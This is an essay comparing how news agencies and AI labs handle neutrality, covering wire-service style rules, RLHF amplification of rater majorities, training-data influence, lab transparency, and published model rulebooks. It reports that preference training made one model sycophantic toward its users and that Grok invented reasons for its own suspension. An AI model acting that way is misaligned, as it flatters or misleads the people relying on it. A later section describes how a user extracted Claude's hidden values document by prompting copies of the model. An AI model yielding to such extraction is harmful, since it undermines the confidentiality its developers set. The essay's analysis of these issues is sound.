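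Readers could compare the standard, the result and the correction, which is much more than many publishers offer. But the correction did not explain how the story came to be published. Readers learned more only because someone leaked internal messages, obtained by Semafor, in which an editor supported publication because she could not imagine that an American intelligence official would be wrong about this. The messages make the failure look more like the desk's than one reporter's.

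Readers mostly can't see earlier drafts either. An agency may rewrite a running story many times in a day. A reader who opens it in the evening usually sees the latest wording and the time of the update but no list of changes, whereas Wikipedia's software keeps every version of an article.

### "Terrorist"

The Reuters handbook allows journalists to write about terrorism in general, but not to call a particular person, group or attack "terrorist" unless they attribute the word to somebody. The rule became notorious after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Stephen Jukes, then the agency's global head of news, reminded staff in an internal memo that "one man's terrorist is another man's freedom fighter". The Washington Post reported on the memo, and many Americans were outraged. Jukes said that Reuters was trying to treat everyone alike and had staff to protect in dangerous places, and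 the agency kept the rule.

The argument for avoiding the word "terrorist" is that it both describes and condemns, and governments readily apply it to rebels they dislike. A reporter who states who attacked, whom they killed and what they said they wanted leaves out very little that a reader needs. But some attacks fit any ordinary definition of terrorism, so a vaguer word such as "militant" may be less accurate without being more neutral. Wikipedia's editors have the same difficulty in deciding when a claim is "seriously contested". Reuters avoids deciding case by case by never using the label in its own voice. This is defensible if it applies the rule to every side, which anyone with an archive of its reports can check.

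Concern for staff safety is a respectable reason for a rule, but it is separate from neutrality. A rule that Reuters adopted only to keep its reporters alive could favour whichever side was more likely to kill them.

In 2004 newspapers in the Canadian chain CanWest were inserting "terrorist" into Reuters reports. David Schlesinger, a senior Reuters editor, replied that customers could change the copy, but he would prefer that they remove the Reuters byline. He worried that the altered wording could endanger his reporters. Gobright described a similar division of labour, in which the agency supplies the facts and each paper adds its politics under its own name. AP has since adopted a comparable rule. During the war in Gaza it told its journalists not to apply "terrorist" to specific groups or actions except in quotations.

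### The Gulf of Mexico

President Trump signed the order renaming the Gulf of Mexico on 20 January 2025, and AP issued its guidance three days later. AP justified keeping the old name by citing its age, the limited reach of the order and AP's own customers. A news service with a global audience has to use place names that people everywhere recognise, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *AP reporters barred from White House events over editorial style policy* (2025). The news site Axios also reasoned from its audience but reached the opposite answer. It said that its audience was mostly American, so it chose "Gulf of America" and noted the change of name.

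On 11 February the White House turned away two AP reporters from separate events. Three days later it barred AP from the Oval Office and Air Force One indefinitely, though its journalists kept their credentials. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said it was a fact that the water off Louisiana was called the Gulf of America. But the administration was trying to change a rule that thousands of other writers follow. According to AP's legal complaint, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote to AP that the White House had singled it out because its Stylebook "is used by many as a standard for writing and editing".

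AP sued three officials on 21 February. Judge Trevor McFadden refused an emergency order but remarked that the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *The Associated Press v. Budowich*, 2025). On 8 April he granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. He held that a government that admits some journalists to an event cannot exclude others because of their viewpoints. A week later the White House abolished the place it had reserved for wire services in the press pool, the small group that covers the president up close. Reuters and Bloomberg, which had shared that place with AP, also lost their guaranteed access.

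On 6 June the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to suspend most of the injunction. Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Oval Office and similar spaces are not open to the public for speech, so the president may choose which journalists to admit, even by viewpoint. They left AP's access to the larger East Room in place. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, objecting that her colleagues had invented an exception to the First Amendment that the government had not proposed.

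Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Lets White House Exclude Associated Press* (2025) reports that the full court let that decision stand on 22 July. This appears to be the latest ruling in AP's case. *AP, Trump administration argue press-access case before federal appeals court* (Bauder, 2025) describes the hearing of the appeal on 24 November 2025. Rao and Katsas sat on that panel too, this time with Judge Robert Wilkins, according to News From The States. The appeal still seemed to be pending a year later.

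Events in September 2026 suggest that AP would not have been safer without a written rule. Trump barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House grounds over what he called unfavourable coverage, and no style rule was at issue. *A White House press ban was lifted this week* (Boone, 2026) reports that the administration sent each outlet a letter listing stories it objected to, but a judge found the standard in the letters too vague to justify the ban. The judge issued a preliminary injunction on 14 October, according to *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access* (Schroeder, 2026). Two weeks later the three outlets complained that they were still out of the press pool, according to *CNN, MSNOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent* (PBS News, 2026).

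AP gave up valuable access to keep one of its standards, which is some evidence that they are more than a sales technique. But keeping the name was probably good business as well as good principle, because changing it would have puzzled customers abroad and shown every government that AP's style was open to pressure. More than 50 news organisations, including the conservative broadcasters Fox News and Newsmax, asked the White House to relent. AP has published its reasons for the choice, but not whether anyone in the newsroom argued for the new name or for using both names equally.

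### Is it only a ritual?

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman thought journalists follow such rules largely to protect themselves. *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972) drew on her observation of newspaper staff. She described reporters who feared libel suits, reprimands from editors and missed deadlines. They could rarely establish the truth before the paper went to press, so they followed procedures they could point to if anyone complained.

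Suppose a senator claims that the Soviet Union has more missiles than the United States. A reporter can't count the missiles, but can quote the senator accurately and then find and quote an official who denies the claim. It is a fact that both people said these things, and the story now looks balanced, but the reader still doesn't know which country has more missiles. Tuchman also noticed that quotation marks let reporters express an opinion while appearing to withhold it. They could quote a source who would state the reporter's own view, or put quotation marks around a group's name to suggest that it didn't deserve the name.

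Her argument applies well to how the agencies treat the word "genocide". A report that attributes the accusation to a UN commission and then adds Israel's denial protects the agency from criticism by both sides, but readers may learn nothing from it about which side has the better evidence.

I think many reporters would admit that Tuchman was right about the motive, but a self-protective routine can still do some good. A reporter who calls the other side only for fear of a lawsuit sometimes gets an answer that stops the story from running. *The Elements of Journalism*, by Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, argues that objectivity was originally meant to describe the journalist's method, since nobody expected the journalist to be free of bias. Other people can check whether a journalist followed a method. AP's sourcing rules did not prevent the Polish missile story, but they made it clear that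 AP had failed to meet its own standard.

The routines constrain wording much better than the selection of sources and stories. Attribution rules do not oblige an agency to interview a particular expert or cover a particular report. The Reuters journalists who criticised their agency's coverage of Gaza were complaining about such omissions, which are hard to notice from the finished articles alone.

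### The agencies' answers to the six questions

| Question | AP's and Reuters's answer | What readers don't get |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule public? | Largely, in published principles and handbooks | The full AP Stylebook, unless they pay for it |
| Who had a say in it? | Editors, with some advice from outside experts | A vote, or a record of who argued for what |
| Are reasons recorded? | Sometimes, in a short explanation of a disputed choice | The objections, and the newsroom's replies |
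| Can changes be traced? | Partly, through Stylebook announcements and labelled corrections | The earlier wording of most updated stories |
| Is the output checked against the rule? | Yes, by editors before publication and by customers and rivals afterwards | A regular public audit for slant |
| Can an outsider win a correction? | Often, on a plain error of fact | A formal way to overturn a choice of word |

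The agencies' answers are weaker than Wikipedia's on almost every point, yet newspapers with opposing politics keep buying their reports. This is reasonable because reputation, competition, named responsibility and correction provide much of the assurance of neutrality that open deliberation provides for Wikipedia.

An AI lab also has a reputation to protect and many rivals, but these affect it differently than they affect AP. AP sends all its customers the same text, and their editors will notice if it is slanted. A chatbot answers each user privately and varies its wording, so a conservative and a liberal seldom find out that it has treated them differently. Competition may even discourage neutrality, since users often prefer a model that shares their opinions. A lab that sells one model to businesses and governments with different politics is in a position more like AP's.

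An AI lab names fewer people as responsible for its output than a news agency does. An AP story usually carries a reporter's name, and the executive editor, Julie Pace, publicly defended the Gulf guidance. No one signs a chatbot's answer, although a lab could name the person responsible for its rules on political topics. The largest difference is in how errors are corrected. When AP gets a story wrong, it can send the correction to every newspaper that received the story. A lab can retrain its model to give later users a better answer, but the people who read the bad one will not normally hear about it.

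## Find where value choices enter a model's training

To show that its model is neutral, a lab first has to find where it could have taken a side. AP can point to its Stylebook entry on "genocide", but a lab may have no written rule for the word. How readily its model uses the word could depend on the mix of newspapers in the training text, the preferences of a few hundred raters, or a sentence someone recently added to the model's instructions.

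### Eight places to look

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. The lab's data team decides which documents to include and which to repeat. A filter against violent language, for example, will also remove some war reporting. Developers commonly give Wikipedia extra weight.

The lab then trains the model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Staff, contractors or other models write the examples, and whoever writes the example for "Is abortion wrong?" decides whether a good answer takes a side.

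Next, raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The lab gives them instructions, but these may leave a lot open. In a 2022 paper on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant, Anthropic's researchers said they mostly let raters interpret those two words as they saw fit. The lab usually uses the raters' choices, called preference data, to train a reward model that predicts how much raters would like an answer. It then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores from the reward model. In another version of this stage, people choose the principles in a written constitution, and a model does the judging by deciding what those principles imply for each answer.

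Two more choices affect the finished model. The system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message, can include instructions to be even-handed or to avoid a subject. If the chatbot searches the web, somebody has decided which sites it can use and how to rank them. Wikipedia's editors make a similar decision when they list unreliable sources, but they do it in public.

The third column of this table is an inference from how such teams ordinarily work.

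| Where the choice enters | Who makes it | Record the lab probably has | What large closed labs usually publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Data team | Lists of sources, filters and weights | Broad categories of source |
| Example answers | Staff, contractors, other models | The answers and the writers' guidelines | A general description |
| Instructions to raters | Research and policy staff | Each version, and raters' queries | Occasional excerpts |
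| Preference data | Raters, or a judging model | Each pair and the choice, seldom a reason | Some research datasets |
| Reward model | Research team | Settings and test scores | Very little |
| Feedback from a constitution | The constitution's authors, then a model | Drafts, prompts and scores | Sometimes the constitution |
| System prompt | Product staff | Every version | The full text, at some labs |
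| Search sources | Product staff or a search company | Ranking rules and blocked sites | Links to the pages an answer cites |

Most of these records would show what the lab did but not why. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who also have to extend past decisions to new cases. A judge who settles a hard case gives reasons that later judges can use, whereas a rater choosing between two answers about Gaza normally records only the choice.

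### How 60% becomes 98%

A value can enter a model without anyone writing a rule. Suppose raters compare two answers about raising taxes, A in favour and B against, and 60% of them prefer A. Labs commonly assume that such choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a reward r and

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so exp(r_A − r_B) = 1.5.

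The lab then trains the chatbot to maximise its expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is there because a chatbot that chases reward without limit tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates. Its strength is β (beta). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the optimum as

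π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r_y / β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × 1.5^(1/β).

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split of 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, a common setting in published research, the raters' ratio of 1.5 to 1 is raised to the power of 10. It becomes about 57.7 to 1, a split of about 98 to 2. At the same setting, the model would give an answer preferred by 51% of raters about 60% of the time. Whoever set β probably regarded it as an engineering decision, but it also determined how often users would get the minority's answer.

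The calculation assumes that raters behave as the formula says, that the reward model learns their preferences exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the starting model is evenly split. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice, and labs often stop training early, which makes the result less extreme. The raters may also see a third answer that sets out both cases. If most of them prefer it, training will amplify that preference by the same arithmetic. Stray and colleagues found that both sides approve of balanced answers, which suggests that this could happen if raters are shown such answers.

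Xiao and colleagues are more worried about the starting model. If it gives answer A only 1% of the time and β is 1, the trained model will give A about 1.5% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer it. If the starting model never gives one of the answers, the trained model won't either. They call this "preference collapse". When they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, it often gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer answers are less probable.

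To fix this, they replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the trained model's split matches the reward model's. In tests on two small models, this reduced a measure of the mismatch by 29% and 41%. But a lab might not want an exact match. If 40% of raters believe something false about vaccines, the model should not repeat it to 40% of users. Matching also makes the choice of raters more important, because their split becomes the target.

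An experiment with real opinion questions supports the general worry. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, using five combinations of training methods. On questions covered in training, all five combinations produced models whose answers were more lopsided than their training data. This happened even when the models were trained only to imitate example answers, so the β penalty can't fully explain it. The lean was weaker on other questions but still present.

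Amplification largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, as many chatbots now do, although they still leaned towards the majority in their data. The models were also small and were answering multiple-choice questions. But Liu and colleagues found two other effects that should concern a lab. Once a model had a lean, training it on balanced preference pairs left most of the lean in place, although training it on balanced example answers removed it. When they used a leaning model to teach a smaller one, the lean carried over even though the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. A lab that trains on another lab's model may therefore introduce political leanings that it can't find by searching the data for political content.

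### Values that nobody at the lab chose

Reward models seem prone to leaning left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested three publicly available reward models on pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, and all three favoured the left-leaning ones. To test whether left-leaning raters had caused this, the researchers trained new reward models on datasets of true and false statements, after removing openly political items. The new models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases.

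The lean may have appeared because the left-leaning statements were more accurate on average, or because they merely sounded more like the true statements in the training data. The underlying models may also have picked it up in pretraining. A lab would need to know which explanation is right, because it should not train a model to be less accurate for the sake of balance.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that found a mild to strong left lean in most leading models, and argues that the lean is inevitable. That claim is too strong, because some of those studies found that models leaned right on certain topics, and a lab can train or instruct a model to present both sides.

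Preference training can also teach a model to agree with its user. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the open model Olmo 3 7B did so more than twice as often after preference training, although nobody had written a rule in favour of flattery. For about half of the preference pairs, the developers treated a large model's answer as better than one from a model about a fiftieth of its size. A chatbot that agrees with liberals and conservatives alike may please both, but it fails the uniform standard of neutrality, under which its answer should not depend on who is asking.

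Outsiders can put values into the data too. A volunteer group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians has made 125 edits that add factual material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, including those on McDonald's and the American senator Dianne Feinstein. In 2026 researchers tested whether such edits could influence a model. They took a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on 236 documents. Half came from the group's edits, and the other half were unrelated Wikipedia articles used as controls.

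The researchers then estimated how much each document had affected the model's predictions on 170 questions. On questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all edits by the group, in all five orders in which the researchers presented the documents. On other questions about the same companies and people, about five of the top ten were the group's edits, as expected by chance. A separate copy of the model, trained only on the group's material, became better at predicting that material.

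This shows less than it may seem to. Training on a subject normally makes a model better at predicting text about it, and the group's edits would be a tiny fraction of a large model's training text. The researchers also measured predictions, not what a chatbot tells its users. But a filter for falsehood or abuse would not have caught the edits, because they were factual. A campaign can shift the emphasis of training text by adding only true statements, and a lab that relies on Wikipedia also relies on Wikipedia's editors to notice such campaigns.

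### What labs keep secret, and why

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best measure of what labs disclose, scores companies on 100 items of information about their main models. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall reflects stricter scoring, since this edition kept only nine of the earlier items unchanged. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

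The scores for individual subjects are more useful here. "Data acquisition" covers where the training data came from, including the instructions given to the people who produce it. "Data properties" covers the data's size and make-up. "Behaviour policy" covers what the company says the model should do, including the system prompt.

| Company | Overall score | Data acquisition | Data properties | Behaviour policy |
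|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 | 31% | 15% | 67% |

Apart from IBM, these companies disclose far more about how their models should behave than about the data that makes them behave that way. The scores are for models from 2025, and some companies may have changed their practices since. The index also records whether a company disclosed something, but few of its items cover purpose, and none covers why a model treats a political dispute as it does.

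When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing the training data or method. The competitive argument is plausible because a rival could copy a good data recipe. Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits also discourage disclosure. The safety argument is that people could use the details to build dangerous models or get around safeguards. Labs can also fear that disclosure will invite gaming. Announcing how heavily a lab weights Wikipedia would give campaigners a reason to edit more articles, and a company that publishes its neutrality test may be tempted to train its model to pass it. Some companies declined to take part in the index for simpler reasons, and one said its team was too busy.

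These are fair reasons to withhold a data recipe or the details of a safeguard against weapons, but poor reasons to withhold the instructions that tell raters how to judge an answer about abortion. A rival would gain little from copying those instructions, and anyone who gamed them would mainly learn what the lab considers fair. IBM earned every available point for describing how it built its model, so disclosure is at least possible. But IBM sells to businesses that want such assurances, and it has less to lose than a company with a popular chatbot.

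### What open models leave unexplained

If every lab published everything, the secrecy that labs choose would end, but their models would still be hard to understand. Much remains obscure even in models that developers have already opened up.

"Open" usually means only that anyone can download the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A few projects release much more. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, makes the OLMo models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists what the institute released for one generation of them: the model, its full training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of versions saved during training.

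Even with all this material, researchers still struggle to explain OLMo's politics. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared the model's leanings on US Supreme Court cases with the views in its fine-tuning and preference data, and found no significant correlation. That was a weak test, because only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in one dataset and 10 in the other. Rosser and Lee used a more direct test. They removed the fine-tuning examples that seemed responsible for a trait and trained the model again. Its liberal lean and its habit of presenting both sides barely changed, possibly because it had already learned them at an earlier stage of training.

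Open data also doesn't explain the developers' decisions. To teach the next generation of models to reason, they used worked reasoning from Chinese models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that they filtered out examples with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values". They explain that the first filter removes responses with at least 5% Chinese characters to keep the model working in English. Their account of the filters does not define "Chinese political values" or give a reason for removing them, and it lists no equivalent filter for American political values. This is a value choice about politics, and a critic who disputes it has to guess at the case for it, though the reason may be easy to guess and the released code may show what the filter catches. The developers also chose between versions of the model partly by asking "vibe-test" questions and judging the answers informally.

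Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers also released its data and code, has a more deliberate procedure. Its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. *Apertus* (2025) describes a survey of 163 Swiss residents on the articles. Of those who did not answer neutrally, an average of 97.3% agreed that chatbots should follow them. This is limited evidence of agreement on how chatbots should answer specific questions, because the articles are principles such as treating people with courtesy and preventing harm. People who agree that a chatbot should be fair may still disagree about what a fair answer on immigration would say.

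The developers left that decision to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They separated controversial prompts from the rest, had Qwen3-32B rate possible answers to them from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, and used the ratings to train Apertus. The instruction to Qwen3-32B ended with "Don't think or explain. Answer with only the number."

The judge returned only a score, which was practical because short replies take little compute and the developers had many answers to rate. Anyone can read the charter, run the same judge and check its scores. But a Swiss voter who thinks Apertus is unfair about immigration can't find out why one answer scored 7 and another 4. An explanation from the judge would have had the same weakness as Grok's accounts of its own suspension. It would have been more useful for the developers to take a sample of contested questions, write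 down which answer they thought the charter required and why, and then check whether the judge's scores matched.

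## Write the rules down and publish them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have written much longer rulebooks than the charter behind Apertus. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Each document has a passage on contested moral and political questions, which is either company's closest equivalent to Wikipedia's NPOV policy.

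### The Model Spec's levels of authority

Much of the Model Spec concerns which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) sorts them into five levels. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks, and no instruction in a conversation can override them. OpenAI can vary System rules by product or by the user's age. Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, can change Developer rules. User rules are defaults that a user or developer can switch off by saying so. Context alone can override Guidelines, the weakest level. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed some swearing.

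The main neutrality rule, "Assume an objective point of view", is at the User level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users need to rely on objectivity, so the model should depart from it only when somebody explicitly asks. If earlier chats suggest that a user is conservative, ChatGPT should still give its standard answer about taxes. This is roughly what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality. But a user who asks for the conservative case should get it, because another rule requires the model to argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion on request.

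Under the objectivity rule, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Questions about fundamental human rights are an exception. If a user asks whether genocide is justified, the model should answer that it is wrong, a judgment NPOV doesn't allow Wikipedia's editors to make.

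OpenAI's rule is that when a topic has several sides, the model should describe the significant views fairly, make the strongest case for each, and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI concedes that the rule may be controversial, because the model will stay neutral on some matters that people find morally offensive.

### A promise about hidden instructions

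OpenAI could publish this rule and then undo it in private, because it can add system messages that users don't see. It has promised not to do so in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Its March 2026 account describes a commitment never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity". The October 2025 Spec expresses this commitment by barring customisation, personalisation and localisation from overriding any principle above the Guideline level. Objectivity is one level above it.

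The promise is specific enough that a leaked system message could show OpenAI had broken it, but it has gaps. The word "intentionally" makes it partly a promise about motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. The Spec also exempts localisation done to comply with the law. If a government required chatbots to use its preferred name for a disputed sea, OpenAI could comply without breaking the promise, although it also commits to being open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. The promise also doesn't protect the rule against avoiding sensitive subjects, "No topic is off limits", because that rule is only a guideline. A separate rule forbids the model to refuse controversial topics in pursuit of an agenda.

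The promise doesn't bind other companies that build chatbots on OpenAI's models. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the correct response is to argue against it. OpenAI admits that the user may not know about the developer's instruction, and relies on its usage policies to catch some forms of deliberate deception. Reuters has a similar problem with customers who rewrite its copy, but it wanted one of them, CanWest, to remove the Reuters byline.

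### Who drafts the Spec, and how it has changed

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. OpenAI reports that consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely enough. It doesn't name the people who approve changes or explain how they settle persistent disagreements. Outsiders can send comments, and pilot studies with around 1,000 people led to some changes in early 2025.

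OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists ten default behaviours, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In an example of the second, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The ideal reply says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and a reply that firmly contradicts the user is marked as worse. OpenAI asked for comments on this principle in particular because it was unsure how a model should avoid reinforcing misinformation and how to determine what is factual.

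In February 2025 OpenAI put its neutrality rules under the heading "Seek the truth together" and added a commitment to "intellectual freedom". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says this means people should be able to explore and debate any subject with a model, as long as it doesn't cause significant harm. By October 2025 the Spec gave a reply much like the one to the flat-earther as an example of a violation. The user calls taxes bad and asks the model to change their mind, and the model declines because they are entitled to their opinion. Unlike the flat-earther, this user asked for an argument, but the model is still not supposed to persuade people who haven't asked.

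Later revisions mostly concerned other subjects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version gave the Root level its name and placed it above System, and the December version added rules for teenagers. The version of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for neutrality because people often build a political claim into a question.

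The largest reorganisation came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI replaced the Model Spec's main headings, including "Seek the truth together", with five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, counts this as the eighth version and compares it with the August text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models increasingly need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

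The new version keeps the objectivity default. The model can take a side when a user asks but should otherwise approach questions objectively, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red-line principles, which contain the promise about system messages, unchanged. So OpenAI seems to have moved its neutrality rules without altering them much. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new default of following relevant social norms, which could cause trouble because the local norm favours one side on some political subjects.

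### Claude's two constitutions

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. It was a list of several dozen short principles, many adapted from outside documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. One principle taken from the Universal Declaration required the model to choose the answer that discriminated least on grounds including political opinion.

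Anthropic used the list in two stages of training. In the first, the model wrote an answer, criticised it using one of the principles and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and Anthropic used its choices as preference data.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with an essay of more than 20,000 words, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make biological weapons. Most of the rest describes the character and values that Anthropic hopes Claude will have, and explains why. Anthropic says it uses this constitution at several stages of training. Claude models write training material based on it, including example conversations and texts about the constitution, and rank possible answers by how well they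 fit it.

Under the constitution, Claude should be as reticent on political and other divisive subjects as a professional who serves the public. By default, it should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should stay accurate about politically sensitive facts and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should usually make the best case for a view if a user asks for it. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults, for example to make a debating app that argues one side.

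### A constitution that came out early

The public first saw a version of the new document when a user extracted it from Claude Opus 4.5. In late November 2025, days after the model's release, Richard Weiss was trying to obtain its system prompt when its output included a reference to an unfamiliar section, called something like "soul overview". He gave the opening of this text to several copies of the model, had each continue it, and kept the passages that matched. The resulting text had more than 10,000 words about Claude's values and conduct.

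A model can easily invent a plausible document about itself, as Grok invented reasons for its own suspension. The agreement between copies was better evidence, because invented text would probably have varied between them. Askell settled the matter a few days later by confirming that Anthropic had trained Claude on a real document of this kind. She said that the extracted text was mostly faithful, though not perfectly accurate, and that Anthropic intended to publish the full version. Anthropic published it in January, in a longer form.

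Anthropic may have wanted to finish the document before publishing it. Earlier in November, it had also published some of the traits it trained into Claude for political subjects. Still, people were using a model whose main statement of values they could not read, and the constitution on Anthropic's website was still the 2023 list. A lab that wants credit for publishing its rules should publish them by the time it releases the model trained on them.

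### What Google, Meta and xAI publish

Other large labs had published much less by the end of 2025. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app mostly list kinds of harmful output to avoid. A separate overview of the app adds a very short neutrality rule that Gemini should offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. It did not publish a rulebook for this, although it had a detailed one for its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters obtained that internal document, which set out in more than 200 pages what the chatbots could say, and Meta confirmed it was real.

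xAI publishes the system prompts for Grok. These are the actual instructions the model receives, so they are closer to its behaviour than a statement of principles, but they reveal nothing about training. In July 2025 one of them told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Wikipedia's editors judge due weight partly by newspapers, whereas Grok's instruction treated the opinions in them as suspect from the start and put no other measure in their place.

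The field is still growing. Constantin notes that Microsoft published an AI rulebook of its own in September 2026.

### Would two readers decide a hard case alike?

A rule constrains a publisher only if readers can agree on what would break it. The four rules below differ greatly in this respect.

| Rule | What it requires | How much space each view gets | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
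| Wikipedia's NPOV | Represent all significant published views without taking sides | In proportion to prominence in reliable sources | Nobody, even by consensus |
| Reuters on "terrorist" | Apply the word to a particular person, group or attack only with attribution | Not covered | Customers, in their own versions |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Describe significant views fairly and take no stance on most moral questions | In proportion to acceptance and evidential support | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |
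| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Give balanced information in neutral terms and don't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues | Not specified | Businesses that build on Claude |

Two readers would nearly always agree on whether a sentence breaks the Reuters rule, because they only have to look for the word and the attribution. But the rule covers so little that a report could follow it perfectly and still give one side nine paragraphs out of ten.

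Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza. The Spec's exception for human rights doesn't help, because the user is asking whether genocide happened, not whether it would be wrong. One reader might treat this as a factual question and expect an answer based on the best evidence, which could mean stating the UN commission's conclusion, while another might treat it as a topic with several perspectives and expect an account of each.

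The second reader would still have to work out the proportions. The Spec refers to a view's "level of acceptance" without specifying whose acceptance counts. Israel's denial has a good deal of support among governments and some countries' publics, but less among genocide scholars. Acceptance and evidence can also conflict, and the rule gives no way to weigh one against the other. Jimmy Wales and Wikipedia's editors had the same disagreement, but the Spec is vaguer than NPOV, which at least ties proportion to reliable sources.

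*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes the related complaint that popular opinion seems to determine how much attention a view gets, and even what counts as true. It proposes that models separate empirical claims from value judgements instead. On Gaza, a model could set out how many people have died, what Israeli officials have said and what the legal definition of genocide requires, and then explain where people disagree. That would be a better answer than two matching paragraphs. It would not remove the difficulty, because the central legal question is whether the evidence proves an intent to destroy a group, and experts dispute how to infer intent from conduct.

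Claude's constitution leaves even more open. Its reference to missing consensus raises the same question of whose consensus matters, and the passage on even-handedness has no rule for how much weight each view should get. Two careful readers could defend quite different answers about Gaza. The passage does exclude some behaviour, since both readers would probably agree that a model violates it by volunteering its opinion on abortion or using one side's slogans.

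*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence of such disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had several models judge whether answers to prompts chosen to be difficult complied with OpenAI's Spec, and the judges agreed only moderately. The result may not hold for human judges or easier prompts, but labs increasingly use models as judges in training. OpenAI also has a procedure for finding out whether its automated grader, the human reviewer or the scoring guide was wrong when the grader and reviewer disagree.

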